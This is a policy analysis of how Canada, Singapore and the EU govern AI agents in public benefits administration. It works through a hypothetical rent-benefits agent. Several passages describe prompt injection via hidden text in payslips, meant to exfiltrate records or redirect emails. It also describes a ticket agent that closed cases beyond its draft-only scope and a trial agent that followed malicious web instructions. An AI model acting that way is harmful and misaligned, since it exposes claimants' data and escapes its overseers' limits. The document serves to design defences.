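An agent should start with permission only to view and draft. The department can add permission to send, update or publish only for the steps that need it. The Secretariat also recommends a unique identity for each agent and caps on how often it can act. For example, a cap on hourly payments would limit the losses from an agent stuck in a loop.

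A person should review any action that changes a system, such as sending a letter, spending money or updating a record, unless its expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it. Changing an address is easy to reverse but can still expose the man's letters to a stranger, so a clerk should confirm it.

This rule could require a lot of labour. If a clerk needed three minutes to check each payment, 10,000 payments a week would take 500 hours, or about 13 full-time staff. The Government of Canada asks for "resourced" checkpoints, with a plan for how much oversight the agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with fatigue. Its *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* adds that departments should not invest in technology they lack the capacity to understand and maintain, or regard AI as a way to replace employees. But the government plans to spend $1 billion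 on AI while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026). Departments may therefore lose the staff they need for the checkpoints as they adopt more agents.

Each agent needs a named owner, a delegate for absences and a documented route for escalating problems. When the owner leaves the post, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless another designated person explicitly takes it over. For example, if the head of housing claims left on a Friday without a successor, the agent should not release payments on Monday. Claimants would still need their money, so the office would need clerks who could do the agent's work. The Secretariat warns that people lose skills when they hand tasks to agents. It recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand, mainly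 to compare their results with the agent's. This would also help clerks stay in practice.

The agent must not be able to alter its own logs. The logs should record the tools it used, its actions, any approvals, and the main inputs and outputs. To protect privacy, the Secretariat advises recording the type of information sent to a tool, and the actual values only if oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. In the benefits office, auditors would need the values, because they could not detect a misread payslip from a log showing only that the agent sent "an income figure" to the payment calculator.

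Staff should test the agent with hostile documents and have it treat everything it reads as data to analyse, never as instructions. They also need a way to pause and disable the agent from outside it, and a plan for recovering from actions it has already taken. If the agent's tools, data, permissions or legal framework change, the department should reassess the risks.

### The agent that closed tickets

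The guide illustrates these rules with an apparently hypothetical service agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their requests. Its designers want it only to draft, but during a surge in demand it also starts closing tickets, because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved. Some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

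In the Secretariat's improved version, the agent runs in "draft only" mode and cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it attempts anything resembling a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Employees have a one-click stop button and have already tested a simple way to reopen tickets. When the surge comes, the agent still triggers some closures, but the team notices immediately and uses the activity log to correct them.

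The Government of Canada presents this as a success. It demonstrates recoverability well, but bounded autonomy less convincingly. If the agent couldn't change a ticket's status, employees would have had no tickets to reopen. Perhaps the agent took a permitted action and the ticketing system then closed the request. A department therefore has to test what each permitted action triggers in other software. In the benefits office, saving a draft letter might switch the claim to "awaiting documents" and start a 14-day deadline. The man could then lose his claim for failing to answer a letter that nobody had sent.

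### The binding directive

The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after a fourth review. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments aimed to improve transparency, testing and monitoring, and to make senior officials more accountable. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, as The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reported.

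The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own governing statute, or national security systems. The directive applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system that gives an officer a summary, score or recommendation is covered even if the officer makes the final decision. Pilots are also covered if their results affect real clients.

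The directive also covers systems that don't use AI. It would probably have covered Robodebt's program, which matched data about individuals and replaced an officer's judgement about their fortnightly income. But the department might have argued that the program only automated a calculation, which the directive does not cover.

For each system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Departments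 complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and must publish the final result.

The next table combines the score bands with requirements from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft of the latest amendments. The final wording may differ slightly.

| Level | Score and likely effect | Outside review | Notice and explanation | Human involvement | Approval |
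|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25%: little or no effect, brief and easy to reverse | None | Notice to clients; published explanation of the system | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50%: moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Also individual reasons for refusing a benefit or service | Same as Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
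| III | 51–75%: high and difficult to reverse | At least one expert | Same as Level II, with a notice directing clients to the published explanation | A person must make the final decision | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100%: very high and irreversible | At least two experts | Same as Level III | Same as Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and required the same approvals at those levels. It required no notice or specific approval at Level I. The draft also told departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. For example, if clerks in the benefits office changed 2% of the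 agent's recommendations in March and 9% in June, the office would have to find out why.

### Grading the benefits agent three times

The benefits office could introduce its agent in three stages, starting with read-only access. The risk scores are invented, because the real ones would depend on the answers to all 65 questions.

| What the agent does | Autonomy level | Risk score | Impact level | Clerk's role |
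|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents and summarises them | 1 | 68 of 169 (40%) | II | Assesses the claim and does the rest |
| Also drafts letters and recommends awards | 2 | 80 of 169 (47%) | II | Approves each letter and award |
| Also sets awards and releases payments | 3, as proposed | 95 of 169 (56%) | III | Must make the final decision on each award |

If the agent only checked that the man had filled in every mandatory field, the directive wouldn't apply. Once it summarises his income for the clerk who decides the claim, the office has to assess it. At Level II, the office would need an outside expert's review, a notice to claimants, reasons for each refusal and an assistant deputy minister's approval. An agent with read-only access can't change records, but a summary that omits a payslip can still lead the clerk to refuse the claim.

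The office must update the assessment when the agent starts drafting, because its functions have changed. With these scores, the office's duties under the directive stay the same, but under the guide the agent should now have a "draft only" label, and a clerk should confirm each letter before it goes out.

Making payments raises the agent to Level III. At that level, a person must make the final decision on each award, and the deputy head must approve the system. Staff also need recurring training that covers the system's technical aspects. The agent could still release the money after a clerk's decision, but the office couldn't let it set the award by itself, as it had proposed to do.

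If the office scored at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, it could reduce the risk score from 95 to about 81, or 48% of the maximum. The agent would then return to Level II, which does not require a human to make the final decision, and could set awards without direct human involvement. The guide would still recommend a checkpoint before each payment but would not require one. There is a case for lowering the score, since an office with good audit trails and an effective appeals process is safer than one without them, but the payments would be no easier to recover.

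Questions about data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points, while the section on the system's capabilities, developer and accountabilities accounts for only 17. The payslips are equally sensitive whether the agent only reads them or also pays the man, so a payment credential might raise the score less than expected for the power it gives the agent. Singapore gives more weight to what an agent can do.

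### Where the scheme is weak

The strictest rules for agents are in the guide, which is not binding, while the binding directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions. An agent that maintained the benefits office's database might make no decisions about claimants and still delete all their records. The office would still have security and privacy duties, but the directive's impact levels would not apply. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* reported that government reviewers had criticised the directive's narrow scope in an unpublished report. The government has amended the directive several times since 2019 without extending it beyond administrative decisions.

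Departments also score themselves, and the Government of Canada tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for protections it can't confirm, but it also gives a lower risk score to a department that hasn't investigated a danger. A reviewer may notice the gap, and under the 2024 draft, reviewers were to examine the assessment as well as the system. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that review starts only at Level II. A department that mistakenly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the review that might have found the mistake.

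The Government of Canada's directive also covers systems that make one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one. If the office used one agent to judge whether payslips were genuine and another to recommend awards, the directive would cover both. The boundary is less clear for minor tasks. Checking for blank fields, calculating an amount by a published formula and sending an email triggered by a keyword can each fall outside the directive, but together they might determine whose claims a clerk sees first.

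The clerk's final decision can also become a formality if staff gradually start to treat recommendations as decisions. The guide calls this "automation drift", a term that also covers agents that gradually move beyond their approved scope. The Secretariat recommends monitoring how people behave as well as how the system performs. A clerk who approved 200 awards a day without changing any might be working with an excellent agent or might have stopped reading the files. The office could find out which by having another clerk decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the agent's recommendations.

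AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for stronger controls on advanced AI, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group compared these controls to those in aviation and nuclear power. Such controls would be excessive for an agent that checks forms for blank fields, but are more reasonable for one that can stop thousands of people's income in a day. A safety case would require the department to justify its confidence in that agent in more detail than a questionnaire does.

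### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on how well departments follow the directive. The federal AI Register, published as an early version with basic features, combines information from existing sources, including published impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament. It helps people find out where the government uses AI, but it isn't a compliance record. If a system in the register has no published assessment, the department may have broken the rules, or the system may not be involved in administrative decisions.

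The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, lists several uses that could affect people's money or legal status. The department that runs Employment Insurance uses AI to address a backlog of claims that need recalculating, and the immigration department uses it to speed up routine applications for temporary work permits. The note is dated 18 June 2026, six days before the deadline for older systems, but contains no figures on how many of them had met the requirements. The 2024 draft proposed an annual public summary of departments' reports, which would make such gaps easier to see.

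No published federal audit appears to have tested compliance with the directive across departments. The closest recent evidence comes from Ontario, which has its own AI rules. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined a facial recognition system that verifies people's identity for online services. The auditors found that the responsible ministry had not addressed gaps in the supplier's test reports, and called for more testing for bias. This doesn't show that federal departments have made the same mistake, but a department could fail to notice that a supplier's tests were incomplete and still report in its own assessment that the system had been tested.

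## Singapore: risk judged by what the agent is able to do

Under Canada's questionnaire, giving an agent a payment credential may raise its risk score only a little. That change matters much more under two frameworks from Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, wrote one for any organisation that uses agents. GovTech, the government's technology agency, wrote the other for developers, who use it to list what an agent can do and work out which safeguards it needs.

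### A voluntary framework

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. It is for organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The framework has no separate rules for public bodies. Singapore's agencies also have an internal technology policy, IM8, which matches controls to a system's level of risk (GovInsider, *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*).

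IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. Organisations should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable for the agent, use technical controls and tests throughout its life, and give users the information and training they need.

The assessment distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal). An agent that follows a fixed procedure to release payments has less autonomy than one that plans its own searches of a read-only database, but its action-space lets it do more damage.

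An organisation judges the possible impact by considering how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent sees sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily staff can reverse its actions. Autonomy and complexity make errors more likely. Access to external systems counts towards both impact and likelihood, because the agent can leak data through them and attackers can use them to reach the agent.

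IMDA lists types of harm: erroneous, unauthorised or biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It provides no scores or cut-offs. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI into classes of risk. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it can accept once its safeguards are in place.

In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos filled this gap by grading its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and another 30% with an engineer's approval, and does not handle the remaining 10%. The first group includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos considers fully reversible. But someone may have already read confidential files by the time an engineer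 withdraws their access.

### Limits built into the design

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions the model is supposed to follow. If the benefits agent should never pay more than $2,000 at once, the payment system should reject larger amounts, regardless of the agent's prompt. Developers can also build a fixed procedure into the software, isolate risky tasks from other systems, and prepare a way to take the agent offline. Users generally should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

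A person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. IMDA counts payments and outgoing communications as irreversible. It also suggests that the system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. In the benefits office, a payment that needed approval at 6 p.m. would wait until a clerk arrived the next morning.

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after receiving feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers to the risk factors. It also covers conflicts between agents, such as when one offers refunds to settle complaints while another blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA advises managers to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, to detect careless approval. It also recommends against using OpenClaw, an open-source personal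 assistant, as supplied in critical settings, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, which would rule it out for benefit claims.

### When a supplier provides the agent

Suppose the benefits office buys its agent from a software company that built it on another company's model. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform and tool providers, the companies that build the agent, the deployer and the end users. One organisation can have several of these roles. The deployer, here the benefits office, remains accountable for the agent's actions.

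The contract determines how well the office can meet that responsibility. IMDA advises deployers to settle each side's obligations on security, performance and data protection, and to require suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data. The deployer should also check that the product has strong authentication and records which tools the agent uses. If these features are missing, the deployer should consider another product, an in-house system or a narrower use, perhaps one without sensitive data. The benefits office would have trouble excluding sensitive data, because the agent needs access to payslips to assess a rent claim.

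A supplier may also update the model after the office has tested it. Under the revised framework, such an update may require a full governance review. The office can't review the update in time unless the supplier warns it, so the contract should require advance notice and, ideally, let the office keep the old version until the review is complete.

Inside the organisation, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses. Staff who use agents follow the rules and report problems. This division makes the people who control budgets and policy partly responsible. But IMDA allows an organisation to link an agent's identity to a person, a department or even a supervising agent. This is weaker than Canada's advice to name an owner, and could leave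 a claimant's complaint with a department where nobody feels responsible.

IMDA emphasises transparency for members of the public, who should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. IMDA also suggests telling users about their own responsibilities, such as double-checking the agent's information. This is reasonable for a programmer who can test code, but the man claiming help with his rent probably can't check whether the agent has applied the benefit rules correctly, so the office would have to do that for him.

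### From capabilities to controls

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) first appeared in July 2025, and IMDA refers developers to it for a fuller list of controls. Khoo, Foo and Lee explain why it grades agents by capability in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025). Separate rules for every tool would soon become outdated, since many products do the same thing and one product can do several things. A capability combines an action with the means to carry it out. According to GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework*, an agent that can open a command terminal but has no permission to run commands therefore lacks the capability to run code.

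ARC examines three elements of a system:

| Element | What it includes | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Model, tools, instructions and memory | The model misreads a payslip |
| Design | Links between agents, permissions and monitoring | One agent passes the wrong income to another |
| Capabilities | Thinking tasks, such as planning; interactions, such as searching the internet or making payments; operations, such as running code or changing files | The agent pays the wrong person |

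Every agent has baseline risks that come from its components and design, and each capability adds its own. For each risk, developers identify the element it comes from, how the failure happens and what hazard results. The agent may perform badly, an attacker may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The hazards include data breaches, loss of service, biased decisions and the spread of false information. For example, an agent that can query a database might repeat the same search until the database stops responding for everyone.

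Khoo and colleagues link 46 risks to 88 controls in a draft register. Level 0 controls are fundamental requirements, Level 1 controls should be adopted or adapted, and Level 2 controls are best practice for high-risk systems. Developers score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. For cautious organisations, including governments, GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests addressing a risk if both scores are at least 3, or if the impact score alone is at least 4. Developers then adopt the relevant controls or explain why they haven't, and assess the risk that remains.

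### Letting the benefits agent send email

Suppose the office lets its agent email claimants, landlords and employers, instead of only drafting letters for a clerk to send. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* classifies autonomous email as "official communication". The register lists inaccurate promises and confusion about who wrote the message as risks specific to this capability. Email also makes two existing risks worse, because the agent can now send the personal data it reads to people outside the office.

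The scores below are invented, but the controls and their levels come from the register. The published version appears to put some controls beside the wrong risk. For example, the notice that AI wrote a message appears under copyright. The table therefore matches controls to risks by the controls' wording.

| Risk | Example | Impact and likelihood | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate promise | The agent tells the man that his rent support is approved, and he signs a longer lease | 4 and 3 | Human approval for sensitive messages (Level 0); approved templates (Level 0); another way to contact the office (Level 1) |
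| Confusion about authorship | He believes an official has studied his claim | 2 and 4 | A notice that AI wrote the message (Level 2) |
| Exposure of personal data | An email asking the landlord to confirm the rent also gives the man's income | 4 and 3 | A filter for personal information in the agent's output (Level 0) |
| Prompt injection through a file | Hidden text in a payslip tells the agent to email other claimants' records to a stranger | 5 and 4 | Threat scans of outside files (Level 0); human confirmation of high-impact actions (Level 0) |

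With these scores, the office would have to address every risk except confusion about authorship. Under ARC, it could therefore omit the AI notice, but IMDA would still expect it to tell the man he was dealing with an agent.

The two frameworks also differ on human approval. IMDA treats sending any communication as irreversible, while GovTech's control for official messages covers only sensitive matters. If the agent sent one email per claim, checking them all would take about 500 hours a week, as long as checking every payment. If a fifth of the emails were sensitive, checking only those would take 100 hours. The agent might then automatically send a template email asking for a missing payslip, but the office would still have to test the template, because a wrong deadline could make the man lose his claim.

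An agent can also use one capability to get around the limits on another. The office might let the agent email only the address in each claimant's record, but the agent can also change that address. Hidden text in a payslip could make it replace a claimant's address with an attacker's and then send the claimant's documents there. The agent's permissions would allow both actions. To prevent this, the office could block emails to a new address until the claimant had confirmed it through the old one.

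Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities can create new risks when combined, but they leave these to the final assessment of remaining risk. GovTech Singapore provides no standard template for that step because the result depends so much on how the agent is used. Even after working through the whole register, a team would therefore find this attack only if a developer thought of it.

### What this approach catches and misses

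Grading agents by capability can identify risks that Canada's impact levels miss, such as those from an agent that only maintains the office's database. ARC counts the agent's ability to delete files as a risk, and its Level 0 controls include keeping recoverable versions. Giving an agent access to email also triggers a new set of checks, even if its role in deciding claims stays the same.

The approach is less reliable when an agent with few capabilities can have a large effect on people. Canada's directive covers even an agent that only summarises documents, because the summaries can influence a clerk's decision. GovTech partly addresses this by asking developers to consider the setting when they score impact, so the same mistake should score higher in a benefits office than in a marketing department. But the risk rating then depends as much on the developers' judgement as on the list of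 capabilities.

ARC also does not entitle claimants to reasons for a refusal or to an appeal. A list of capabilities would not have revealed that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful. For a public agency, ARC works better as an addition to rules based on the effect on people than as a replacement for them. The benefits office could use Canada's levels to decide who must make the final decision and what explanation the man receives. It could use ARC to decide which tools the agent gets and which attacks to test it against.

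### Use inside Singapore's public service

GovTech has used agents mainly to help its own programmers. In October 2025 it introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and it added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, GovTech first limited them to its own employees and to less critical systems with less access to data. It also blocked connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. By the time the framework was revised, GovTech was beginning to extend the assistants to programmers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

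Constant requests for approval tired the programmers during the first phase, so GovTech allowed some commands to run in an isolated environment without approval each time. The agent still doesn't have free access to other systems. IMDA's account doesn't include figures on productivity, errors or security incidents, so it is hard to tell how well the arrangement works.

GovTech Singapore also applied ARC to a fact-checking system made of six agents. The system's developers considered 35 risks and found that six needed further controls. Four of these involved prompt injection or similar attacks, and the other two were invented facts and unreliable sources. Deleting files scored only 1 for impact and 1 for likelihood, because the system could read the databases but not change them. The team planned small pilots with subject experts before wider use. The published example explains how the team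 chose its safeguards but gives no results on how well they worked. Khoo and colleagues also report no empirical evaluation of ARC as a whole.

Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore jointly tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. The trial covered three possible government uses: checking digital services for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. In the chatbot tests, the agent had trouble copying long answers accurately from screenshots. In some cases it also followed malicious instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses, which a list of permitted sites could make less likely.

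In the social assistance tests, the agent had to include only the personal details relevant to an application. IMDA reports that the agent added unnecessary ones in "a significant number of cases". In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes judged these details relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. The benefits agent could make the same mistake without any attacker, by including the man's payslip when it asks his landlord to confirm the rent.

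## European Union: legal duties on public authorities

The European Union regulates AI by law, whereas Singapore's frameworks for agents are voluntary and Canada's directive is an administrative policy. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers public bodies as well as companies, but its main duties for a system that decides benefit claims will not apply until December 2027. Until then, the strongest limits on such a system come from data protection law and national administrative law.

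The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system. A benefits office that buys a finished agent is a deployer. If it builds an agent for its own use, it is both a provider and a deployer.

### Which uses are high-risk

The Act bans a few practices outright, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and much lighter ones on the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine bans, including social scoring. Software that isn't part of a regulated product is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, four of which matter most to the agencies discussed here.

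| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Public benefits | Judging whether someone is eligible for an essential benefit or service; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that a person will offend or become a victim; evaluating evidence; profiling people in investigations; polygraphs |
| Migration | Assessing risks posed by people who want to enter or stay; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people; polygraphs |
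| Justice | Helping courts to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission includes housing benefits among essential benefits, so the rent claim is covered. An agent that judges eligibility is high-risk even if it makes no payments, as is one that only sets the order in which staff handle applications. The Commission also includes a tool that flags possible fraud for a person to investigate, because a flag can delay or stop a payment.

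In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and human oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk. A high-risk system therefore remains high-risk even if a clerk signs each award, and the office using it must still follow the rules.

The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the Commission notes that this definition excludes some automated decision systems. Robodebt's program would probably be one of them.

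### The exemption for minor tasks

A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment without influencing its outcome. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their reliability or economic situation.

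The table applies the Commission's examples to tools that the benefits office might use separately.

| What the tool does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Converts payslips to text and files them in fixed folders | Exempt |
| Flags a form with a missing payslip so that the office can return it | Exempt |
| Summarises documents for a clerk who must also review the relevant information in them | Probably exempt |
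| Gives the clerk general references to the benefit rules | Exempt |
| Answers the clerk's legal questions about this man's claim | High-risk |
| Compares his payslips with his record and flags irregularities | High-risk |
| Recommends an award | High-risk |

The exemption may not apply to the summarising tool. The Commission's example concerns medical reports, and the exemption depends on the case handler reading the information behind the summary. Canada's directive covers such summaries, which seems safer if case handlers are too busy to read beyond the summary.

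If one agent does everything in the table, the whole agent is high-risk. Splitting the work between several agents wouldn't change this, because the Commission assesses agents as a single system when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A genuinely separate tool can still be exempt if its output isn't used to examine claims.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database, where outsiders can at least see that they have claimed the exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

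### Why general-purpose agents are hard to classify

The list describes purposes, but many agents are sold for general use. An office assistant that can search files, fill in forms and send emails might arrange meetings in one department and assess rent claims in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive duties depend on the high-risk classification, so an agent with a large effect on people might not be subject to them.

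Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would judge an assistant's purpose by everything the provider publishes about it. If the contract, instructions and advertising present the assistant as suitable for a wide range of work and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes them. A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses isn't enough if the sales brochure shows the assistant deciding benefit claims. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this "much-needed clarity".

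If the supplier clearly excludes benefit decisions in all its materials but the office uses the assistant for them anyway, the office has changed the intended purpose. It can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to document and test a product it didn't build. The legal effect is less clear if a single clerk, without permission, pastes the man's payslips into the assistant and asks whether he qualifies.

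Little official guidance deals specifically with agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary". *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took a similar position while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its future work.

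### What the supplier and the authority must do

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the supplier will have to build an agent that the benefits office can control, and the office will have to exercise that control.

| Subject | Supplier (provider) | Benefits office (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
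| Monitoring | Manage risks throughout the agent's life and collect evidence on how it performs in use | Monitor it according to the instructions; suspend use and notify the supplier and regulator if it may present a serious risk |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Information | Supply instructions that include the agent's limits and expected accuracy | Tell claimants that a high-risk system helps to decide their cases |
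| Assessment before use | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Assess its effect on fundamental rights |

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case, and the provider must help them remain aware of automation bias. For the benefits agent, a safe state might mean that no payment is half processed and clerks can see which claims are unfinished.

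Article 26 complements this by requiring the deployer to give its overseers authority. A clerk who needs a director's permission to press a stop button would have little authority. Australia's rules are weaker on this point because they give accountable owners no explicit power to halt a system.

The office as an organisation has a separate duty to suspend use. If a clerk stops the agent because it is paying the wrong people, and the cause may still be present, the office must suspend use and report the risk rather than restart the agent the next day. A different reporting duty applies once an incident has caused serious harm, including a breach of fundamental rights.

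The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a benefits office, because a claimant might discover a mistake only a year later, when the office asks for money back. Public records or data protection rules can require a different period, and the office has good reason to keep the logs until the time for an appeal has passed.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The assessment must describe how and how often the office will use the agent, which groups it may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the agent and what the office will do if that harm occurs, including how claimants can complain. The office might find, for example, that people paid in cash are more likely to lose a claim because they have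 no payslips for the agent to read.

The office must update the assessment when relevant facts change. It must also send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but it doesn't need the authority's approval. Canada, by contrast, requires approval from increasingly senior officials as the impact rises. According to Uuk, the Commission is consulting on a standard template until 15 January 2027.

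Each member state decides how far its regulator can fine public bodies, so two benefits offices that break the same rule in different countries might face very different consequences.

### What applies now

The European Union postponed most of these duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI, which the 2026 law has since softened |
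| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including benefits, policing, migration and justice |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The reason given in the amending law was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A provider that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, so without standards it has to interpret the Act itself. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025,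 updated October 2026).

A benefits office that launches an agent this month therefore has no duty under the AI Act to provide a stop button, keep logs or assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights. It must take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but under the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee any particular level. If the agent exchanges emails with claimants, the supplier must design it so that claimants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that this rule applies even to agents that are not high-risk.

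Older systems may have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already in use before the cut-off date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly, although under the Commission's draft guidelines public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The 2026 law extends the grace period to new copies of the same type and model. For an agent, the timing will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A supplier might replace the language model twice a year without changing the screens that clerks see, and a regulator could reasonably regard each replacement as a significant change.

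### When no person makes the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers the benefits agent today. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a man help with his rent clearly has a legal effect. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a general prohibition, so the claimant doesn't have to object first.

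There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually need the third, because it has no ordinary contract with the claimant and consent means little from someone who needs the money. Further conditions apply to claims that involve sensitive data, such as information about a disability.

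In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates and sells scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's final step counted. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the lender might not be able to give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

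German law adds that an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act, such as a permit or an order, only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act). An authority could therefore automate a fee fixed by a published table, but not a decision on whether a family's circumstances justify an exception.

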